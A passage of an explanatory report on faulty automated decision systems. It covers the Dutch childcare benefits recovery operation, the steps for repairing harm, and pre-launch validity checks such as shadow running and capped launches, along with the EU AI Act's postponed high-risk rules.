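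Basic compensation for parents came to just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, less than half of that money. The budget also covers administration, further damages, debts and help from local councils. The recovery agency grew from the equivalent of 420 full-time staff in January 2021 to 2,320 four years later.

Even so, the agency could not keep up. At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections to its decisions were still open. Courts had ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

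Parents who lost more than their basic compensation covers can apply for further damages. They can use an online government service, MijnHerstel, or tell their story to SGH, a foundation that helps to estimate the damage. By March 2026, about 20,000 parents had applied, and these two routes and an older one had completed some 3,300 cases. According to a government letter that September, in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), the online route was speeding up. But four out of five parents choose the foundation, even though it takes three times as long to make an offer, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

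The foundation was completing about 300 cases a month and needed to complete at least 675 to finish by the end of 2027, the government's target. That implies around 10,000 cases remain, which would take until the summer of 2029 at the current rate. Palmen has set up a task force to speed up the work.

More people may also become entitled to compensation. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, parliamentary questions dated 3 December, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) refer to a ruling that the State is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent.

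### Repairing the harm in order

Repair has to follow a certain order because an early step can destroy evidence that a later one needs. Suppose the imaginary benefits office has just learned why it wrongly flagged the cleaner.

The organisation running a faulty system should first halt new decisions of the same kind and the effects of earlier ones. If it stops flagging people who are paid every four weeks but keeps deducting money from those it has already flagged, the harm continues. It should tell debt collectors about the halt on the same day. In the Netherlands, 242 parents used an emergency procedure to prevent an eviction or the seizure of their property while they waited for help with their debts.

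Before changing anything, the office should save a copy of the rule, its settings and the data behind each decision. If a programmer corrects the rule and overwrites the old version, the office may no longer be able to work out whom it treated wrongly. It should also save documents that explain who knew what. The Dutch tax authority had a "data vault" of tens of millions of documents about the affair that never reached the parliamentary inquiry, which ended in 2024. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet heeft spijt van niet eerder delen terugvinden 'datakluis'* (2026) reports that an employee knew about the vault in 2022, when officials were still collecting evidence for the inquiry. Palmen learned of it in July 2025, but parliament did not hear until April 2026. The government regrets the delay and denies that it meant to withhold information.

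Keeping everything is also risky because these records contain sensitive personal data. The office can copy them to a separate store that only the repair team can open, and set a date to review which records it still needs.

The next step is to find everyone affected, including people who never complained. For a fixed rule, the office can write a corrected version, run it on every past case and list the results that change. This is harder with a model because a new version gives only another prediction. If the hospital in the care-management example replaced cost with a measure of illness, it could identify patients who would now qualify, but it couldn't be certain who would have stayed healthier in the programme. It would also need records for the patients the original software passed over.

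The Dutch government relied mainly on parents coming forward, so its figures cannot be used to count the victims who did not. It gave applicants a quick first check and then a full assessment. A quick check is itself a decision rule and can contain a mismatch like any other. This one rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised, about a third of all recognised victims. Those parents waited longer, but they would have received nothing if the government had used only the first check.

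The office should then reverse the wrong decisions without requiring anyone to claim. Few people challenge a decision, as in Medicare Advantage, so relying on claims could miss most of the people entitled to repair. Among the cases Johnson and colleagues studied, most organisations that abandoned an algorithm after using it did not reconsider past decisions. For instance, as far as the researchers could tell, employers did not look again at CVs that their software had rejected. But mass reversal is possible. British exam boards reissued grades nationally, Idaho restored people's earlier care budgets, and Australia promised to refund or cancel every debt based on averaged income.

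Automatic reversal works best if the records are enough to establish the correct result. If they are not, the office can cancel the deduction first and investigate afterwards. The corrected rule will probably also reveal people the office overpaid because of its own mistake. Unless the law requires the office to recover that money, it has good reason not to, since another round of unexpected debts would repeat much of the original harm.

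The office also has to correct the information it has passed to others. If a credit agency still lists the cleaner's false debt, a bank may refuse her a loan long after the office has apologised. The office should ask every recipient to confirm the correction, and correct or remove the false flags in its own data so that they are not used to train a later model.

A false debt can also force people to borrow or fall behind on other bills. Dutch public bodies have cancelled €1.06 billion that affected parents owed them. A separate scheme has paid off private debts for 15,502 parents, at an average of €13,921 each.

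Returning the money does not compensate people for interest, eviction, illness or lost time. The office can pay everyone a standard sum, which is faster, or assess each person's loss, which is more accurate. If an assessment costs £600 and a standard payment would exceed the actual loss by £400 on average, the standard payment is also cheaper. It will still be too little for people with unusually large losses, so they need the option of an assessment.

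The Dutch scheme combines the two. About 60% of recognised parents received the minimum of €30,000 after the full assessment, and the average was about €40,400. Parents who then settled a claim for further damages through the foundation received an additional €76,000 or more on average. Members of parliament asked how often the minimum exceeded the actual damage, but the government gave no figure in its answer. Palmen later acknowledged in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) that press reports of possible overcompensation had rightly raised questions.

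Some overpayment is probably justified if it gets money quickly to people a government has ruined financially. But the Dutch scheme has been expensive and slow, because tens of thousands of people still went through individual assessments after the promise of a standard minimum payment. The scheme's further damages cover suffering as well as financial loss, whereas Johnson and colleagues found no system owner in their sample that compensated people for psychological harm.

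Each step depends on records that the office may not have kept for its everyday work.

| Step | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Halt decisions and their effects | Every action that the system triggers, every organisation that acts on its results, and the official who can stop it |
| Preserve the evidence | Dated versions of the rule or model, with their settings, tests and approvals |
| Find everyone affected | The inputs as they stood at each decision, including for people the system passed over |
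| Reverse decisions | The original result, any override, the action that followed, and current contact and bank details |
| Correct data held by others | What the office sent, to whom and when |
| Compensate | The dates and amounts of deductions, penalties and refunds, with letters and notes of calls |
| Choose what to do with the system | Audit results, complaints, running costs and comparisons with other ways of deciding |

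Missing or scattered records slow every step. A Dutch parent's file can run to more than a thousand pages, and staff have to remove other people's details before releasing it. This took an average of 91 days in 2025, when requests had piled up, and 45 days in early 2026. When the agency owed a parent a penalty for missing a deadline, it paid the penalty late in about 3% of cases, often because it had no valid bank account number and could not reach the parent.

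### Repair, replace or abandon

While people are getting their money back, the organisation can decide what to do with the system. The system is worth repairing if its purpose is sound and the organisation can find and correct the fault. The benefits office could compare earnings over a period that matches each person's pay cycle. It should test the new rule on past cases for which it has independently established the correct results, and look for related faults. If it fixes only four-weekly pay, it will still wrongly flag people who receive back pay, much as Knight fixed one trading system in 2011 and left the others exposed.

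Replacing a system makes more sense if its target or data can't support the decision. Epic gave the second version of its sepsis model different inputs and a different target. An agency that needs fortnightly earnings but has only annual ones should likewise ask employers for payslips or stop making that check. HMRC made a partial replacement when it restarted its Child Benefit checks, keeping the same travel data but changing the process.

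Abandoning a system is the right choice if nobody can measure what the decision requires, if a valid system would cost more than it is worth, or if the aim is unlawful or people have good reason to reject it. Johnson and colleagues point out, for example, that more accurate surveillance can still violate people's rights.

A product can stay on the market after one organisation abandons it. After the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the company behind it renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other cities. In 2023 another police-technology company, SoundThinking, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property. A buyer that drops a product for good reason can help others by publishing what it found.

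The process that replaces a faulty system may be no better, since human decision-makers can be slow, inconsistent or prejudiced. Johnson and colleagues studied how organisations came to abandon algorithms, but not whether people were better off afterwards. If the benefits office goes back to caseworkers, it should audit a random sample of their decisions from the first week, using the same standard that revealed the software's faults.

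## What should be settled before a decision is automated?

An organisation can avoid the cost of repair by finding a mismatch before launch. Checking is cheapest before anyone builds the system, when the organisation can still decide not to automate.

### The case against predicting people's futures

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that organisations should not use predictive optimisation unless they can first justify it. (Barocas and Narayanan co-wrote both this paper and the textbook.) The term means using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is an example. Software that plans police patrols is not, because it makes decisions about places, and neither is a hand-written benefit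 rule, because it predicts nothing.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight that have serious consequences. These eight systems inform decisions about bail, child-welfare investigations, hiring, support for students, loans, suicide checks, extra medical care and life insurance. Their developers typically promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. The table lists seven shortcomings that Wang and colleagues think undermine those promises.

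| Shortcoming | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student is likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, so extra support won't keep her |
| The target differs from the goal | Nobody can observe all crime, so developers predict arrests, which also depend on whom the police watch |
| The training cases differ from those the system meets in use | In some places that use one bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so it leads courts to detain too many people |
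| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS, with 137 inputs, did no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a model with two inputs nearly matched it |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants |
| Proper appeals use up the savings | None of the eight systems seemed to offer people a satisfactory way to contest a decision |
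| People adapt to the system | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their own |

Unequal errors can be mathematically unavoidable. Suppose 50 of every 100 defendants in group A would reoffend, and 20 of every 100 in group B. A tool flags 50 people in group A, 30 of them correctly, and 20 people in group B, 12 of them correctly. In both groups, 60% of its flags are correct and it finds 60% of the people who would reoffend. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who would not reoffend, or 40%, and only 8 of 80 in group B, or 10%. In general,

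share of harmless people flagged = s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

where p is the share of the group who would reoffend, s is the share of those people whom the tool flags, and v is the share of flags that are correct. If p differs between groups, an imperfect tool that finds any reoffenders can't have the same s, v and rate of false flags in both. Developers have to choose which of the three to make unequal, and Wang and colleagues say they rarely explain their choice.

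Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of all seven shortcomings in all eight systems. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developers and the organisations using them show otherwise, and offer 27 questions for them to answer. In the 2024 version, they argue that these shortcomings cause predictive optimisation to "fail on its own terms".

The evidence that these shortcomings are common is stronger than the evidence of how much harm they do. Wang and colleagues chose well-documented systems with serious consequences, not a random sample, and some of their evidence comes from similar products or their own analysis. They also go too far in saying that technical changes can't overcome any of the shortcomings. In the care-management software, one of their eight systems, changing the target to a much better proxy removed most of the racial gap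 in illness at equal scores.

### Better than what?

The most common reply is that the existing process is flawed too. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that officials should ask whether software would work better than the existing process, not whether it would be perfect. They recommend deciding case by case and looking for a demonstrable improvement. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) write that algorithms generally outperform people at forecasting and at pursuing a specified goal.

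Formulas often have only a modest advantage over clinicians. In the median study, formulas were right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%, according to Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025). That is 50 fewer mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, a considerable benefit in a large programme. But the benefit depends on the recorded outcome being what matters. If the record is wrong in 2.5% of cases, the formula might have no advantage. In the worst case, the formula would match the record in all those cases and the clinicians would not, so both would actually be right 70.5% of the time.

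Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, think it is far too optimistic to expect machines to make better decisions about people than people do. They are equally sceptical that people and machines will decide better together.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave its shortcomings in place or cause other serious harm. Coglianese and Lai want evidence of improvement before officials switch. They disagree mostly about what to do when there is no good evidence either way. It seems fair to expect the organisation to provide the evidence, since it has the records and can run a comparison. But it should examine its existing process just as closely, or it will keep a bad process only because nobody has measured it.

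An organisation should compare the software with other alternatives as well as with its current staff. Wang and colleagues suggest fixed priority categories, a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, and simple formulas that people can work out by hand, which match machine learning on a range of tasks. A lottery might suit research grants or college places, but not bail. The organisation may also be able to provide more of whatever is scarce. Liu and colleagues point out that a model takes money and staff time to build and maintain, which the organisation could spend elsewhere.

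### Questions about validity

Suppose a council rents out 10,000 homes and wants to prevent evictions. Its debt advisers can phone 50 tenants a month, and currently phone those who owe the most rent. A supplier offers a model that predicts which tenants the council will evict within a year, so that advisers can phone those at highest risk instead.

The council first needs to consider validity, which is whether the system measures or predicts what its use requires. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) proposes a set of questions for checking this and gives hypothetical answers for a child-welfare hotline. The most useful question is what the staff would ask an oracle who knew the future, because to answer it they must state what they want to know before they look at the data they have. The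 table simplifies the questions and adds the council's answers.

| Question | Child-welfare hotline | Council |
|---|---|---|
| What is the decision, and what counts as success? | Whether to investigate a report. Not investigating is a success if the child is safe | Whom to phone. A call is a success if it saves a home |
| What would staff ask an oracle? | Will this child suffer harm or neglect in the next year? | Will this household lose its home within a year if nobody phones? |
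| Which recorded outcome comes closest, and for whom is it wrong? | Another call about the child. People report poor families and families of colour more often at the same level of risk | A court eviction. Tenants who leave after the first warning letter never reach court |
| Does the decision affect the outcome, or whether anyone records it? | An investigation can bring help, and the agency removes children only after investigating | Earlier calls saved some tenancies, so those tenants look safer than they were |
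| Why should each input matter? | Past neglect may raise the risk, and regular care from a grandmother may lower it | Missed rent may raise the risk, and years of regular payment may lower it |
| How will future cases differ from past ones? | A change in the law required teachers and sports coaches to report concerns | The council is about to take over 2,000 homes from another landlord |
| What benefit would justify the remaining gaps? | The model can summarise records that staff have no time to read | Advisers could reach tenants before their debts grow |

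Coston and colleagues also describe several ways to test a measure. It should agree with any better measure of the same thing and distinguish that thing from others that resemble it. The council's model, for example, should distinguish tenants who can't pay from tenants whose housing benefit always arrives four weeks late. A measure should also predict related events. Researchers who studied Allegheny County's screening tool found that its score, which predicts removal from home, also identified children at greater risk of a hospital visit for an injury. Checking whether a measure looks plausible is the weakest test, because it rules out only absurd measures.

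Coston and colleagues prefer open questions to a checklist because a checklist can encourage staff to assume that the system will go ahead. This is plausible, but they had not tested it. They call their questions a sketch and had not yet tried them with practitioners. They also warn that good answers are not enough to justify a system. The council would need to check its answers against evidence, since a confident but mistaken team could answer every question.

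### Seven matrices for foreseeing harm

In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) offer a method for comparing ideas before anyone develops them. They looked for gaps between how well a model needs to perform and how well it realistically can. Performance here means how well the model meets a human need, so a model that accurately predicts something useless performs badly.

Researchers collected 478 incidents in which AI had done harm without deliberate misuse, and merged similar ones into 261 cases. They then added 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies, so only about a third of the 774 cases involve known harm. Over a year of weekly discussions, five researchers worked out why the systems had failed and sorted the reasons into seven matrices. Each matrix has three rows and three columns, and a team decides where its idea belongs in it.

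| Matrix | What the team compares | Most worrying combination |
|---|---|---|
| Required performance | Expected performance, and the minimum that is useful and safe | The task needs excellent performance and the model can't achieve it |
| Disparate performance | Expected gaps between groups, and the importance of avoiding them | Large gaps where unequal treatment does serious harm |
| Cost of errors | Expected performance, and the severity of errors | Frequent, severe errors |
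| Data quality | Quality of the data, and the task's tolerance for poor data | Poor data and low tolerance |
| Model unobservables | Importance of missing facts, and their effect on performance | The model lacks facts that are crucial to the decision |
| Expectation of errors | How often users expect errors, and how many they can tolerate | Frequent errors in a task that tolerates few |
| Error detection and mitigation | Ease of noticing errors, and effort needed to correct them | Errors that are hard to notice and costly to correct |

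The first three matrices are the main ones. The data-quality and unobservables matrices help a team estimate performance, and the last two help it judge how serious the errors would be.

Saxena and colleagues applied the matrices to three pairs of existing systems, including one pair from Allegheny County. Errors in the county's hotline tool can separate a family without cause or leave a child in danger, so Saxena and colleagues judge that the tool would need excellent performance, which the county's incomplete records can't support. A second tool, Hello Baby, uses similar records to predict whether a newborn will enter foster care by age three, but the county uses the result only to offer voluntary help. Moderate performance is enough for this tool because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary offer, and families whom the model misses can still use services open to everyone.

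The comparison shows that how well a model must perform depends heavily on what an organisation does with its predictions. The council's model looks acceptable because an unnecessary phone call does little harm. If the council later used the same scores to decide whom to take to court, the same errors would do serious harm.

Nobody has properly tested the matrices as a forecasting method. Saxena and colleagues already knew which of the six systems had attracted criticism when they placed them in the matrices. About 28 outside researchers, data scientists and designers gave feedback, but nobody compared teams that used the matrices with teams that didn't. The results also depend on the team's own judgments. A hospital team that believed spending was a good measure of illness would probably rate its billing data highly and see no problem.

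### Assumptions that could turn out to be false

The council can reduce that danger by writing down the assumptions behind its problem description, together with the evidence that would refute each one.

| Assumption | Check | The council will reject it if |
|---|---|---|
| Court evictions represent lost homes | Contact 100 former tenants who left owing rent | More than 20 left under threat of eviction but before a court hearing |
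| The rent account shows who is behind | Compare 100 accounts with benefit payment dates | More than 5 tenants appear to owe rent only because a payment is due |
| Earlier calls have not distorted the records much | Train the model again without the tenants whom advisers phoned | More than a tenth of the 500 highest-risk tenants change |
| The model will work for the 2,000 new homes | Test it on the other landlord's past tenants | It finds less than half of the evictions there |
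| A phone call helps the tenants whom the model selects | Phone a random half of them during a small launch | The two halves are equally likely to lose their homes |

The limits are a matter of judgment, but the council should set them before it sees the results. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on the model may decide that 30 early departures out of 100 are acceptable. The assumptions should also cover the staff and steps the system relies on. If HMRC had recorded after its Child Benefit pilot that the results depended on checking payroll first, moving the check would have contradicted a written condition.

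The case for writing down assumptions is based on past failures like this one, not on trials. But writing them down takes little effort and gives a later reviewer something definite to check.

### Cases that experts work out for themselves

The council should next ask two experienced housing advisers to assess 200 past cases independently, without seeing the model's scores. The advisers also need documents from outside the database, such as bank statements, benefit letters and notes of conversations. The sample should include plenty of cases that might cause problems, since a random sample may contain few.

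Suppose 40 of the tenants are waiting for a benefit payment. The advisers agree that four are at serious risk, but the model flags 22. If the advisers disagree about only three of the 40, ordinary differences of opinion can't explain the gap. The council has found a mismatch between the rent account balance and serious risk. Before retraining the model, it can correct the balance for payments that are due.

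This method has better support than the question lists and matrices, because independent checks have found serious faults in real systems. Researchers found the sepsis model's weakness when they tested it against a clinical definition instead of billing codes. Experts can still share the developers' assumptions, so at least one expert should come from outside the project.

### Running the system without acting on it

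The council can then run the corrected model beside its existing process for three months. The model selects 150 tenants over that time, but the advisers keep phoning the 150 who owe the most. This is often called silent or shadow running, and researchers used it to test the second sepsis model.

The council doesn't need to examine every case. Suppose 90 tenants are on both lists. They can't affect which list is better, so the advisers only need to review the 60 whom the model alone chose and the 60 whom the old rule alone chose, without knowing which are which. They find that 33 of the model's 60 needed help, compared with 21 of the old rule's 60. A difference this large would be unusual by chance, so the model probably does find more people in need, about 12 more every three months. (If advisers find anyone in urgent danger during the review, they should of course phone them.)

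That result doesn't settle whether to buy the model. For the same money, the council might hire another adviser, who could phone 75 more tenants in three months. Even if only 20% of them needed help, the adviser would reach 15 who did, more than the model's 12.

Silent running is a good way to measure what a model would have selected, but it can't show whether the calls save homes, whether advisers trust the scores too much, or whether the decisions will distort later data.

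### A small launch that can stop

If the council can't recruit another adviser and goes ahead with the model, it should start with a cap on the number of cases, based on how long a mistake takes to show. When a fault takes six weeks to appear, a system that sends 20 letters a week will have sent 120 by then, and one that sends 2,000 will have sent 12,000. The council should raise the cap only after it has the results of the previous stage, which HMRC did not wait for in its first Child Benefit rollout.

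The council decides to use the model for 20 of its 50 monthly calls and to keep the old rule for the rest. Because some tenants will have paid before the adviser phones, it accepts that about 10% of those the model selects may owe nothing. It writes down that it will stop the launch if eight or more of the first 40 owe nothing. With this limit, the council has about a 4% chance of stopping a sound launch if the true share is 10%, and about a 94% chance of stopping the launch if the true share is 30%.

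Other stopping criteria should cover harm that averages can hide, such as the model almost never selecting tenants from a particular group. Random audits can continue after launch to catch errors that the criteria miss.

The official who can stop the system, such as the head of housing, should also approve the problem description. This official should not need the supplier's agreement to stop the system, and the council should tell tenants and advisers who the official is.

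A cap by definition limits the number of people a faulty system can affect. There is less evidence that stopping criteria and named owners make organisations stop a faulty system sooner, because the Knight Capital and HMRC cases only show what can happen without them.

### When to ask the questions again

The council's evidence applies only to the process it tested. It should review the relevant assumptions whenever the data, the staff or the purpose change:

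- **Data:** If the government starts paying housing benefit to tenants instead of directly to the council, missed rent will mean something different.
- **Staff:** If a call centre replaces the debt advisers, the council will no longer know whether a phone call helps.
- **Purpose:** If the council wants to use the scores in eviction decisions, it should treat the model as a new system, because an error could now cost someone their home.

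A small correction to the telephone script may need only a few test calls, not a new trial. If the system's purpose changes, the council should return to the first question, whether to automate at all. Coston and colleagues recommend constant re-evaluation because the conditions that justify a system can change.

### The European Union's AI Act

The law can require some of this preparation. The EU's AI Act classes many systems as high-risk, including those public bodies use to assess eligibility for benefits and those lenders use to score credit. The company that provides such a system must test it against measures chosen in advance, design it so that a person can override or stop it, monitor it after launch, and manage its risks throughout its life. An organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, and suspend its use if it appears to pose a serious risk.

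These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin for most listed uses on 2 August 2026, but a few weeks earlier the EU postponed them in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the current dates:

| Systems | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as benefits, credit and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
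| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. The European Commission asked for them in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The Commission wanted to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards, but the Council and Parliament chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties may therefore begin before all the standards are ready.

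Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out that the postponement doesn't affect duties that already applied, such as the bans on certain practices. Systems in use before the new date will generally have to comply only if someone significantly changes their design, although the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes one kind of mismatch easier to find. It lets more organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act previously gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The permission now extends to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI. Obermeyer and colleagues needed to know patients' race to discover that equal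 scores meant different levels of illness. The amendment also weakens a duty to train staff. Organisations must take measures to support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

Critics disagree about whether the Act requires too much or too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks it places excessive demands on high-risk systems and that the amendment mainly gained time without solving this problem.

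### Other rules on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In most of these cases the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the country's version of these rules to permit more solely automated decisions, with stricter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about these decisions and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention.

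Since 2019, Canada's directive has required federal departments to complete an impact assessment before launching a system. The result assigns the system to one of four levels, and higher levels have stricter requirements, such as outside review and a final decision by a person.

In their 2011 guidance on model risk, American bank supervisors recognised that a bank can lose money from a model that is fundamentally wrong or from a sound model that it misuses. They told banks to have people who did not build the model check whether its concept was sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with outcomes. These reviewers needed enough knowledge and influence to get the model changed.

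Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the measures on openness, auditing and review that the aged-care department failed to follow. In 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle.

### Can a duty of process prevent an error of substance?

Most of these rules require an organisation to assess, document, oversee or explain, but it can do all of that and still have the wrong target. Coston and colleagues make this criticism of the British government's Data Ethics Framework, a self-assessment that covers user needs, unintended effects and biased data but not core questions of validity, such as the choice of proxy.

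Human oversight mainly corrects errors in individual cases, as the successful Robodebt appeals showed. Data protection rules can fail to cover systems in which an official makes the final decision but nearly always accepts the software's result, although the 2023 credit-score ruling narrows that gap.

The AI Act's rules on data deal more directly with how the problem is described. They require providers of high-risk systems to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A company that predicted cost to find patients in need would have to state in writing that it assumes cost reflects need, and a regulator could question that assumption. But for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, providers assess their own compliance, so an outsider may not examine the assumption until someone complains.

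The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. It would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging, because dividing annual pay by 26 involves no AI. Canada's directive does cover hand-written rules, but it exempts mere calculations, which leaves a similar gap.

The bank guidance goes furthest in checking the substance of a model, because it requires independent experts to assess whether the model makes sense for its purpose. Banks also have a strong reason to listen to them, since they lose money when borrowers default unexpectedly. A benefits agency that claims a false debt may gain money at first, so it might need an outside reviewer, such as the auditing body that the Royal Commission recommended, even more than a bank does.

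Robodebt also shows the limits of requiring more procedures, because officials concealed doubts that government lawyers had already raised. Publishing the rule would have helped more than adding another internal form.

### The cost of waiting

Checks also delay systems that work. If the council's model is sound, running it silently for three months means that advisers miss about 12 households they could have helped. But a flawed model, such as one that counts late benefit payments as unpaid rent, might reach 15 fewer households every three months than the old rule, or 120 fewer over two years if nobody noticed.

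Let p be the chance that the model is flawed, and suppose silent running would reveal the flaw. The delay is worthwhile if

120p > 12(1 − p),

or if p is above about 9%. If the council would notice the flaw within three months anyway, only 15 households would be at stake, and the delay would be worthwhile only if p were above about 44%. A long trial is therefore easiest to justify when errors are serious and would take a long time to discover. If errors are minor and quick to show, the council could go straight to a small launch with a cap.

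The EU's postponement involves a similar trade-off on a much larger scale. Providers have 16 more months to prepare for the rules on listed uses, which may spare them from building compliance systems that the eventual standards would make obsolete. During those months, the high-risk duties will not protect people who apply for benefits, loans or jobs.
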